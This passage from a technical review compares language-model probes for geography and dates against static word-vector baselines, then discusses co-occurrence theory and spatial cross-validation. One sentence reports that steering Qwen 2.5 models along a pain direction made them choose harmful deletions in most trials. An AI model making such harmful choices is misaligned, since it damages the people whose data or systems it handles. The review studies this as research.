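The coverage column matters because Barenholtz scored each set of vectors only on the names it covers. If the probe had guessed the mean for the 15% of places that GloVe doesn't cover, its $R^2$ would have been about 0.42 instead of 0.50 (assuming those places are spread over the world like the rest). For fastText, the same adjustment gives 0.54. But a name counts as covered even if only one of its words has a vector. A railway station in a small village may therefore have been represented by the vector for *station* alone, which would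 lower the static scores.

More training text doesn't reliably help. The Word2Vec vectors were trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, and the GloVe vectors on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire. Word2Vec does better than GloVe on places but worse on dates, presumably because news stories seldom mention people who died centuries ago.

An $R^2$ of 0.5 still allows large errors. When Barenholtz split the items at random into five parts and tested on each in turn, the median GloVe error was 12 degrees of latitude and 34 degrees of longitude, about the difference in longitude between Paris and Moscow. For Llama-2-7B, the median error was 3 degrees of latitude and 8 degrees of longitude. For year of death, it was 174 years with GloVe and 101 with Llama-2-7B.

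### What changed from the first version

The first version of Barenholtz's paper made static vectors look much closer to language models. It used 100 cities and 194 historical figures instead of the released data. On the cities, GloVe scored 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude, and Word2Vec scored 0.66 and 0.87. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.91 for the largest Llama-2 model, so these scores suggested that word associations alone might provide most of the language model's success.

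The test set had only about 20 cities, and the items were easy. Barenholtz chose cities from around the globe and identified people by surnames or single names unlikely to mean anything else, such as Homer and Hawking. He acknowledged that this selection might favor static vectors, but argued that the small sample probably made the comparison conservative, because a probe with fewer training examples has less chance of finding the signal.

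In the larger test, GloVe's scores for places fell to 0.47 and 0.53, although the probe had hundreds of times as many training examples. The items were harder. A major city often has a distinctive name that occurs thousands of times in text, while many of the released places have names made of common words. Scores for year of death changed less. GloVe's rose from 0.46 to 0.50, and Word2Vec's fell from 0.52 to 0.42.

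On the same items, Llama-2-7B's $R^2$ is higher than that of the static word vectors by 0.29 to 0.38 on places and by 0.21 to 0.36 on year of death. This lead is too large for averaged word vectors alone to explain the language model's accuracy. The revised version of the paper therefore adds other static representations, including a stronger one, to find out where the lead comes from.

### Static vectors for tokens and entities

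Llama-2-7B has its own static vectors, the input embeddings of its tokens. The average embedding of the tokens in a name predicts coordinates and dates nearly as well as fastText does, and the last token's embedding alone is only slightly worse on coordinates.

These starting vectors come from the same training text as the rest of the model, so the size of that text can't by itself explain the rise from about 0.55 to 0.88. The improvement comes from how the layers process the name. A static model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens might still do better than these starting vectors, because a transformer can store associations in its layers and has little need to put them all in its starting vectors.

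Barenholtz's strongest static baseline uses entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns them from the words around links to each entity's Wikipedia article and from the links between articles. Each vector represents a specific place rather than a spelling, so Dallas County, Iowa, and Dallas County, Texas, have different vectors.

Such vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. These items are easier for every kind of representation, so a fair comparison has to score all of them on the same subset:

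| Vectors | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.53 |
| fastText, averaged over words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. On year of death, they come within 0.02 of Llama-2-7B's activations, using a fixed list of 300 numbers per person.

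Llama-2-7B clearly outperforms entity vectors on places, and the gap is easier to see in distances than in $R^2$. The median error is 758 km with Llama-2-7B, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, and 2,448 km with entity vectors, roughly the distance from London to Athens. The entity vectors leave about twice as much variance unexplained. If the two error distributions had the same shape, the typical error would be only about 1.4 times as large, but the median error is more than three times as large, so the shapes must differ. Most likely, the predictions from Llama-2-7B are close to the true positions for most places and far off for a minority, while the errors with entity vectors are more evenly spread.

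Barenholtz argues that much of Llama-2-7B's advantage consists of assigning places to the right country, with a smaller improvement in positions within countries.

### Identity and Wikipedia links

Entity vectors have an advantage over a transformer because someone has already looked up which entity each item refers to, while the transformer has to infer this from a few tokens. For an obscure county with a common name, this may be the hardest part of the task. Barenholtz acknowledges this advantage and calls the entity baseline "an existence proof". It shows that a fixed vector is enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once the right entity is known.

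The objection also suggests what the transformer's layers contribute. Gurnee and Tegmark cite research that traces factual recall to the early and middle layers, where the network retrieves information about a subject at the last token of its name. Their own probe scores rise over the first half of the layers. The network may first identify the entity and then retrieve a set of associations much like an entity vector. If so, its activations could predict year of death as well as they do even if the network has no timeline.

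A second problem is that Wikipedia2Vec trains its entity vectors on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the places and their coordinates. It also trains on the links between articles, which makes the overlap more serious. An article about a village often links to its district, its country, its railway line and neighbouring villages. These links contain a lot of information about which places are near each other, and Wikipedia's editors put it there deliberately.

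Llama-2 probably trained on many of the same articles too, but as text. GloVe also trained on Wikipedia text and scores only 0.48 and 0.55 on these items, so the text alone is not enough to produce a score of 0.79. The difference could come from identifying each entity, from the links, or from how Wikipedia2Vec is trained. Training entity vectors without the link network would show how much of the score depends on links.

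Despite both objections, the existence proof still shows that a high $R^2$ doesn't require a network to compute anything from the name at test time. But hyperlinks and entity identities contribute to the vectors, so the result doesn't show that ordinary word associations alone can produce an $R^2$ of 0.79.

### Subtracting the static part

If a transformer's apparent map consisted only of word associations, removing those associations from its activations should remove the map. Barenholtz tests this by fitting a linear regression that predicts the activations $A$ from the static vectors $S$ of the same training items. This divides the activations into two parts:

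$$A = SB + E ,$$

where $SB$ is the part that the static vectors predict and $E$ is the remainder. He then trains a new probe on $E$ alone.

Removing any large part of the activations might lower the probe's performance, so he compares the result with two controls. The first removes random directions that account for the same share of the variance. The second repeats the original procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong items, to check whether the regression step alone causes the drop.

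Neither control deals with a basic limitation of the test. If the regressions have no penalty, $E$ is uncorrelated with $S$ on the training items. A probe on $E$ therefore can't predict any part of the latitude that the static vectors already predict. Its score follows from two others:

$$R^2_E = R^2_{A,S} - R^2_S ,$$

where $R^2_{A,S}$ is the score of a probe that receives both the activations and the static vectors. Barenholtz ran such a combined probe with GloVe. Adding the GloVe vectors to Llama-2-7B's activations left the scores at 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, so the activations already contained whatever GloVe could contribute. GloVe alone scores 0.47, 0.53 and 0.50. By this formula, removing the static part should leave about 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death. Ridge penalties and the change from training to test items would shift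 these figures somewhat.

Suppose that two directions in the activations contained a perfect map of the world. The probe's $R^2$ would start at 1 and fall to 0.53 for latitude after the removal, because GloVe predicts the other 0.47. Removing random directions would leave the map almost intact. GloVe vectors from the wrong places would predict almost nothing about the activations, so subtracting their predictions would change little. The drop would therefore look specific and meaningful by both controls, even though the network had a perfect map.

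A drop in this test therefore shows that the activations and the static vectors share information about location, but it can't show that they organize it the same way. The score that remains is evidence against the strongest version of the static explanation, since the activations contain something GloVe lacks that accounts for roughly another 0.4 of the variance in latitude. But subtracting one original score from the other gives almost the same number.

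A stricter version of the test first removes everything that country membership predicts. With Llama-2-7B, also removing the static part lowered the within-country correlation for latitude from 0.55 to 0.46, while removing matched random directions lowered it only to 0.54. So the static vectors share some within-country positional information with the activations, but most of the correlation remains after the static part is removed.

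### The same baseline for pain and emotion

Barenholtz also applied averaged word vectors to claims about pain and emotion. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, subtracted the average activation for control sentences from the average for sentences about painful situations. The resulting direction distinguished pain from the controls in all 25 language models they tested. Averaged static vectors of the same sentences also separate the two groups, and they rank descriptions of painless injuries well below descriptions of pain, as the language models do. The language models separate pain from the controls more cleanly, though, and they consistently distinguish it from excitement, which the static vectors don't. For emotions, Barenholtz used stories by a language model that was told not to name the emotion or use its synonyms. Static vectors picked the right one of 12 emotions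 for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that avoids the word *desperate* can still mention the debts, arrests and divorces that tend to occur near that word in text. Static vectors can't address experiments that change a model's behavior. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose harmful deletions in 51 to 94% of trials, up from 0 to 5%.

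### Larger and newer models

Llama-2-7B is the largest transformer that Barenholtz tested, which he lists as a limitation. Some comparisons with larger models need no new experiment because the static scores stay the same. Llama-2-70B scored 0.911 on places, 0.32 to 0.41 above the static word vectors, and 0.835 on year of death, 0.26 to 0.41 above them. Godey and colleagues found that scores on the same places rise with model size in many model families, so static vectors that matched the transformers of 2019 fall further behind as models grow. Finding out whether the largest models also have a different kind of advantage, such as more accurate positions within countries, would require running the detailed comparisons on their activations.

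Evidence from later models is thin. In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) probed Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same places. The probe predicted three coordinates on a globe instead of latitude and longitude, so that places on either side of the 180th meridian counted as neighbors. Its average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km). However, jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country when asked where they were. The probe's errors would probably have been largest on those places. The result therefore doesn't show whether Llama-3 improves on Llama-2-7B's 758 km, which is a median over a different selection of places.

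*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* tests much newer models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) on a different task. The models receive coordinates in Los Angeles or London and have to describe the location, and their answers are scored by similarity to descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before any additional training, two of the three models scored worse than listing descriptions picked at random. They may know little about individual neighborhoods, or they may have scored low partly because their answers were not written in the style of a listing, as the random descriptions were. The static baseline has no direct equivalent here because the task has no place names to average.

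### Which way the inference runs

Barenholtz treats "a representation of the world" and "distributional associations" as competing explanations for a probe's success. The argument from static vectors assumes that they contain only associations. If that is true and a probe still succeeds on them, its success on a language model isn't evidence of anything more.

The same results can also support the opposite conclusion. If accurate predictions are evidence of a map, and static vectors support fairly accurate predictions, then static vectors contain a rough map too. Commenters on jacob_drori's post discussed this question before Barenholtz's paper existed. One suspected that very simple models would produce something similar from the statistical associations between nearby place names. The writer gwern agreed that people had long extracted such knowledge from word vectors. He observed that some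 people reject claims about language models because Word2Vec can do much the same and "obviously" isn't a world model. He called this "a modus ponens/tollens thing", meaning that the same conditional can support either conclusion, depending on which premise one is surer of.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Louwerse and Zwaan, for example, derived their layout of American cities from word statistics without any coordinates. Liétard and colleagues took the improvement in larger models as a sign that models can learn geography from patterns of word co-occurrence. The first version of Barenholtz's paper describes those patterns as "a compressed relational map of geography, climate, and history".

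Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Accuracy alone can't support that argument on either reading. If word associations are superficial statistics, then such statistics account for about half the variance. If they amount to a rough map, then a table of co-occurrence counts contains one too, so having a map doesn't distinguish a language model from the table.

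The issue also affects newer studies of time. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* reports that one model's output vectors put political speeches in nearly chronological order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. It concludes that such vectors "encode grounded information about the real world", although it names changes in grammar as a possible explanation. Political vocabulary also changes over time, so testing averaged word vectors on the same speeches would show how much of the order can be recovered from the words alone.

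Barenholtz proposes that every study of this kind report results for static vectors on the same items and describe both how large the model's advantage is and what it consists of. A large advantage can consist entirely of better sorting into countries and centuries, the type of information that word associations already provide.

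## Why word co-occurrence can produce a map

The word counts behind static word vectors contain geography because people often write about nearby places together.

Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, measured this tendency for the top 100 US cities in more than 500,000 *Guardian* articles. They fitted a gravity model,

$$c_{ij} \propto \frac{c_i c_j}{d_{ij}^{\,\beta}} ,$$

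where $c_{ij}$ is the number of articles that mention both cities, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers that mention each one, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Across all articles, $\beta$ was 0.23, so doubling the distance cuts joint mentions by about 15%. The effect depended heavily on the topic. For disasters, which tend to hit neighboring cities together, $\beta$ was 0.61 and doubling the distance cuts joint mentions by about a third. For human-interest stories it was 0.03, so distance hardly mattered.

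Texts can also link nearby places indirectly, through shared topics. *From Topic Networks to Distributed Cognitive Maps* (2020) cites a proposal by Adams and McKenzie that texts about nearby places have more similar topics than texts about distant ones. Articles on two Norwegian villages may never mention each other's village, but both are likely to mention fjords and ferries.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show a similar pattern for dates in Wikipedia, where years that are further apart occur near each other less often. They also derive mathematically how such a pattern produces a map or a timeline.

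### From counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues start with a table that compares how often two words occur near each other ($P_{ij}$) with how often they would do so by chance ($P_i P_j$):

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

The score is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and never more than 2. To a good approximation, Word2Vec learns vectors whose dot products match the table of these scores as closely as the number of coordinates per vector allows. The best such vectors are built from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns across the words that multiplication by the table only rescales. If $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvectors and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the factors by which the table rescales them, largest first, then word $i$ gets the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i)$,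 $\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i)$ and so on.

The central assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means that the score depends only on the interval between two items:

$$M_{ij} = C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j) .$$

The pair January and February must have the same score as the pair June and July. The gravity model has the same form, because it makes $c_{ij}/(c_i c_j)$ depend only on distance.

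The main result of Karkada and colleagues concerns $n$ words spaced evenly around a ring. It assumes translation symmetry, a table with no negative eigenvalues, and vectors long enough to reproduce the table in full. After centering, the vector for the word at position $x_i$ is then

$$w_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(k_1 x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(k_1 x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(k_2 x_i),\ \ldots\big] ,$$

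apart from the choice of axes. Every component is a wave, and $C$ determines how large each wave is. If $C$ falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are usually the largest. They prove a similar result for words on a line whose scores fall exponentially with distance.

A linear probe can recover a position by adding such waves. With $r$ components, the share of variance that the best probe leaves unexplained shrinks roughly as $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for a map. This would help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes ordered items fairly well even when restricted to a few principal components.

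### Twelve months

Suppose each month has a score of 6 with itself and loses a point for every month of separation, down to 0 for the month half a year away. (The units don't matter, since a common factor only stretches the vectors.) January's row of the table is

$$6,\ 5,\ 4,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 5 ,$$

and each later month has the same row shifted along by one.

Now multiply the table by the pattern $\cos(30^\circ m)$, where $m$ is 0 for January and 11 for December. For any month $m$, the two months at distance $d$ contribute equally weighted terms, and

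$$\cos(30^\circ(m+d)) + \cos(30^\circ(m-d)) = 2\cos(30^\circ m)\cos(30^\circ d) .$$

The total is therefore $\cos(30^\circ m)$ multiplied by

$$6 + 2\,(5\cos 30^\circ + 4\cos 60^\circ + 3\cos 90^\circ + 2\cos 120^\circ + \cos 150^\circ) = 14.9 .$$

The factor is the same for every month, so the pattern is an eigenvector. Different scores would change the factor but not the pattern, as long as they depended only on the interval between months. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same factor.

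Month $m$ therefore gets the coordinates $1.58\,(\cos 30^\circ m,\ \sin 30^\circ m)$, which places the twelve months in order around a circle. These two components account for 83% of the variance among the month vectors.

### Six towns on a line

Now take towns A to F, evenly spaced along a road, with scores that again fall by a point per step:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5&4&3&2&1&0\\ 4&5&4&3&2&1\\ 3&4&5&4&3&2\\ 2&3&4&5&4&3\\ 1&2&3&4&5&4\\ 0&1&2&3&4&5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

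After centering, the leading eigenvector is half a wave, with a factor of 7.5, and the second is a full wave, with a factor of 2. The coordinates are:

| Town | First component | Second component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.52 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.41 | −0.71 |
| D | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| E | −1.12 | 0.00 |
| F | −1.52 | 0.71 |

The first component orders the towns from end to end, although the input contained only scores. A linear probe on this component alone would fit the true positions with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The fit is slightly off because the component places the towns near each end too close together. The second component has the same value at both ends, so a plot of the two components shows an arch instead of a straight road. The scores don't determine which end is north or how many degrees one step covers, so a probe gets both from its training coordinates.

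The order appears only because the scores keep falling along the whole road. Suppose instead that A and B belong to one country, C and D to a second and E and F to a third, and that the score is 5 within a country and 0 between countries. The first two components then put the three countries at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The vectors would identify each town's country but not which country lies in the middle.

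### Checks on real text

Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and compared them with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. In both, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form a curved line, with components close to the predicted waves.

The evidence for places is looser. US states aren't evenly spaced, so the formulas don't apply exactly. Karkada and colleagues therefore built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous states, in which scores fall exponentially with distance, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, as do the leading components of the word vectors and of two language models. But the researchers compared these maps by eye, and they also set the table's two parameters by eye. Gemma's first component for the states mainly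 picked out names with two tokens, such as West Virginia, so name form accounted for more of the variation in that model than geography did. They left that component out of the comparison.

Real text also departs from the assumptions. The line of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in great detail. *May* sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, although in Gemma the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The Wikipedia table also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A weaker assumption allows for this, but the simple fitted model typically gets the relative sizes of the waves right and not their absolute sizes.

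In a separate test on 17 million words of Wikipedia, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, 2026) found that the interval between two months accounts for 87% of the variance in their scores. Other researchers had found that language models' activations for 188 stars and constellations form a sphere, and Storan and colleagues extended their theory to the night sky. In the same Wikipedia text, scores for pairs of these objects barely correlated with their closeness in the sky (0.01). In four guides for stargazers, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.45, and word vectors built from the guides formed a rough sphere.

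Storan and colleagues picked those four from 24 astronomy books because they showed this correlation, so the result doesn't indicate how common such text is. It does show that a topic's vectors take on its geometry only if people write about it in that order. The sphere was much sharper in Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much guide text, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, would produce an equally sharp sphere. A large model could easily have trained on that much.

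### Erasing the links between months

The circle does not seem to come only from sentences that link months to each other, such as "open from June to August". Karkada and colleagues set the score of every pair of months to 0, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and then computed a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word in a vocabulary of 25,000. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May), and the dot products of the month vectors came close to the original scores.

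They describe editing the table as equivalent to removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but it is somewhat milder because it leaves the other words in those sentences in the counts.

The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* does the opposite, so the two months still differ according to the time of year. A table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The order was lost when the number words *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words.

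Their explanation is a *latent variable*, a quantity that never appears in the counts but influences many of them. Here it is the time of year $t$ that a passage is about. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ when it is most common:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)] ,$$

where $g$ is largest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

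$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)] ,$$

where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model, not an assumption.

The model also explains why the erasure has so little effect. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the months changes only 144 entries, none larger than 2, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, the wave stays among the largest patterns in the table, so vectors with a limited number of dimensions still include it. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the erased block, and the circle would disappear.

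Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same argument applies to geography, with the location a passage is about as the latent variable, but they ran the erasure only on months. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) provides some independent support. It reports that each place name on Twitter has a core area where people use it most, much as each seasonal word has a time of year.

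### Words that follow latitude and longitude

If location influences much of the vocabulary, ordinary words should correlate with it too. Barenholtz tested 15,923 common words after removing the country names, nationalities and other geographic terms on his exclusion list. For each word, he measured how similar its GloVe vector was to the averaged name vectors of 33,500 places, then correlated that similarity with the places' latitude and longitude.

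Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as *learnt*, *organising* and *centred*. Western places were closer to the American university names *ucla*, *purdue* and *baylor*, and southern places to words like *dengue* and *mozambican*. Northern places were closer to words including *theorem*, *xerox* and *caterpillar*, which Barenholtz doesn't try to interpret.

The correlations reached 0.45, so even the best single word accounts for only about 20% of the variance in a coordinate. Barenholtz stresses that he selected the most extreme words from a large vocabulary, so the list is descriptive. Chance could also produce some strong correlations, because places in the same country share vocabulary and don't count as 33,500 independent cases.

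British spelling mostly separates the Americas from everywhere else. It would hardly help a probe tell Britain from Australia, which is about 150 degrees further east. The probe has to combine many such coarse clues, and no single group of words seems essential. In Barenholtz's deletion test, removing the directions for country names had the largest effect. It lowered $R^2$ for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing matched random words, but most of the signal remained.

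### By-product or latent variable

On one reading, the map is a by-product of word statistics and isn't evidence of anything further about what the model represents. Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy can't rule out this reading, though he doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

On the other reading, the statistics have this shape because of facts about the places themselves. Text about tropical places mentions dengue because the disease spreads there. If location influences thousands of word counts, a method that compresses those counts has to recover something close to location, and so learns something about real geography. Karkada and colleagues lean toward this reading when they write that models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone.

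Both readings are compatible with the theorems, and both can explain why the circle survived the erasure. Their predictions differ where text and geography disagree. If the map is only a by-product, places that people describe in similar terms should end up too close together, even if they are far apart. The kinks at the world wars fit this prediction, because the vectors follow the text's coverage of the years rather than their even spacing. For static word vectors, then, the geometry reflects the world only as far as the text does.

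A language model could also combine clues to correct such distortions. If it represents location itself, its errors should depend less on shared vocabulary as it learns more about a place, and an explicit statement of where something is should outweigh the surrounding words. A researcher could test this with a passage about an invented town that lies 50 km north of Oslo but has mangroves, monsoons and a dengue clinic. If a probe placed the town in the tropics, the result would favor the by-product reading. A placement near Oslo would favor the latent variable, provided it persisted when the passage gave the location without naming Norway or any Norwegian city, for example as a distance and direction from places in other countries.

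## Spatial autocorrelation and the choice of test items

Unlike an invented town, nearly every real test place has neighbors in the probe's training data. If Gurnee and Tegmark's roughly 30,000 training places were scattered at random over the world's land, the average test place would lie about 35 km from the nearest one. Llama-2-7B's median error on most of the same places is 758 km, more than 20 times that distance.

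A random split is therefore a weak test. A test village in Tuscany shares words such as *Chianti* and *Florence* with training villages a few kilometers away, and has almost the same coordinates. A probe that has linked those words to the training villages' coordinates will place the test village accurately. It can do this as long as the vectors for Tuscan villages resemble each other, even if the vectors don't put Tuscany north of Sicily.

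### How alike neighbors are

*Spatial autocorrelation* is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. The usual measure is Moran's I:

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of places, $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if two places are neighbors and 0 if they aren't.

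In a simple example, six towns, A to F, lie along a road, and only adjacent towns count as neighbors. Some feature of the vectors has the value 1 for A, B and C, which are in one country, and 5 for D, E and F, which are in another. The mean is 3, so every town's value is 2 above or below it. The product of the deviations is 4 for each of the four neighboring pairs within a country and −4 for the pair across the border. These products add up to 12, which doubles to 24 because the formula counts each pair in both directions. The squared deviations also add up to 24, so $I = \tfrac{6}{10} \times \tfrac{24}{24} = 0.6$. If the values alternated between 1 and 5 along the road, $I$ would be −1. For values in random order, the expected result is $-1/(N-1)$, here −0.2.

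Moran's I can show whether a region has spatial autocorrelation, but, as *TorchSpatial* (2024) points out, raw values from two different regions aren't comparable.

Autocorrelation also makes a large test set less informative than it looks. If $n$ items all correlate with each other at $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent items, which is the *effective sample size*. If a probe's errors for 100 British railway stations correlate at 0.5, the stations count for about two.

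Barenholtz allows for this by resampling whole countries when he calculates how uncertain his scores are. When he compared entity vectors with Pythia-2.8B on 5,984 test places, the difference in $R^2$ was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.05. If those places were independent, an $R^2$ of 0.79 would be uncertain by only about 0.01 either way. His interval is closer to what a few hundred independent places would give.

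### Splits that keep neighbors apart

A researcher can separate test items from their neighbors in several ways:

1. Leave out groups. Remove every place in one country or continent, train the probe on the rest, and score it on the places removed. Repeat for each group.
2. Leave out spatial blocks. Lay a grid over the map and treat each square as a group, so that the split ignores borders.
3. Put a buffer around each test place. Delete every training place within, say, 100 km, refit the probe, and predict that one place. Repeating this with larger radii shows how the error grows with distance from the training data.
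4. Keep items from a common source together. Songs by one artist, buildings in one complex or people from one period all go on the same side of the split.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) compared random splits, blocks and buffers on 100 simulated landscapes. On each landscape, a model predicted a species' abundance from four environmental variables, and its error on the other 99 landscapes served as the true error. Random splits underestimated the true error, while blocks and buffers came much closer to it. A buffer worked if it was as wide as the distance over which the model's errors were autocorrelated. Blocks had to be substantially larger than that, presumably because places on either side of a block's edge are still neighbors.

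Items from a common source cause the same problem. Roberts and colleagues modeled the habitat choices of 43 tracked elk. The model looked outstanding when they split each animal's positions at random between training and test, and clearly worse when they put all of an animal's positions in one set or the other.

Gurnee and Tegmark kept each creator's works, and each New York building complex, on one side of the train-test split. The works' titles include the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", so a probe trained on King's other books could otherwise date this one by learning roughly when he was writing. Gurnee and Tegmark describe no such grouping for the world places, so "Iowa's Dallas County" and "Iowa's Polk County" can fall on opposite sides of the split. They also describe none for headlines, several of which may report the same event in the same week.

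### Forest biomass and the case against blocks

Switching to a spatial split can lower a score sharply. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, estimated the weight of living trees per hectare in central Africa from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables, using inventories of 11.8 million trees. With a random split, $R^2$ was 0.53. When they grouped the data into 44 regional clusters and held out one cluster at a time, it fell to 0.14. When they instead excluded training data within a set distance of each test point, $R^2$ was about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

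A model given only each site's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every buffer size. The 36 variables had apparently served mostly to identify the site's location, which let the full model reproduce values from nearby sites.

The parallel with probing is imperfect because the probe predicts location itself. If a village's region can be predicted from its vector, the vector contains geographical information, even if the probe succeeds by interpolating between neighbors.

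Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that blocks and buffers can make a model look less accurate than it is. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, trained models on samples of 500 points, and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. Random splits were nearly unbiased when the sample was spread over the area, and too optimistic only when it was clustered. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic, and buffers severely so for every kind of sample, because they tested models only at points far from the training data, while most of the map was close to sampled points.

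Wadoux and colleagues also point out that moving test points far enough from the training data to make them independent forces the model to extrapolate beyond the conditions it was trained on. They think this conflict has no proper solution.

The choice between spatial and random cross-validation is still disputed. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that the distances between test and training points should match those the model will face in use. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a software method that does this by removing just enough training points around each test point to reproduce the expected distances.

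A probe, however, is not used to fill in a map, since the coordinates of its test places are already known. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) answers Wadoux and colleagues by saying that it measures transfer to an unseen site, not map accuracy. Researchers who hold out countries can give the same answer. Linnenbrink and colleagues also limit their advice to prediction and acknowledge that explanatory models may need a different kind of test. The charge of pessimism therefore matters little for probes, but extrapolation remains a problem.

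### Held-out countries, boroughs and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one block of items left out. They scored the probes by *proximity error*. For a given item, this is roughly the share of items that the probe places closer to the given item's true position than it places the given item itself. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the probe's improvement over chance that remains when the block is held out.

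| Dataset | Block | Block in training data | Block held out | Lead remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 99% |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 96% |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 94% |

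Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that performance suffers, especially on places, but stays clearly better than random. Model size made little difference to the country result. The 7B and 13B models scored 0.170 and 0.156, and the largest model transferred no better to unseen countries, despite its higher $R^2$ on a random split.

A probe also needs little geographic information to reach an error of 0.164. If it put every Italian town in the middle of Europe, nearly all the items it placed closer to a town's true location than the town itself would be European. By Barenholtz's count, Europe has 29% of the places on the five main continents, so the error would usually be below 0.29. A probe that got only the continent right could therefore do about as well as Llama-2-70B did on held-out countries.

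They also held out whole types of item, to check that the probe wasn't using separate directions for the latitudes of cities and of natural landmarks. For the world places, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. This is good evidence that different types share a representation, but holding out types doesn't keep neighboring places out of the training set, since a test lake may have training towns on its shore.

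### Held-out continents and periods

Barenholtz held out larger blocks. He left out each of the five main continents in turn, and then each of five periods with about 7,300 deaths apiece, the first running from 935 BC to 1150. He calculated one $R^2$ over the predictions for all five blocks together:

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, random split | Latitude / longitude, continents held out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, periods held out |
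| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
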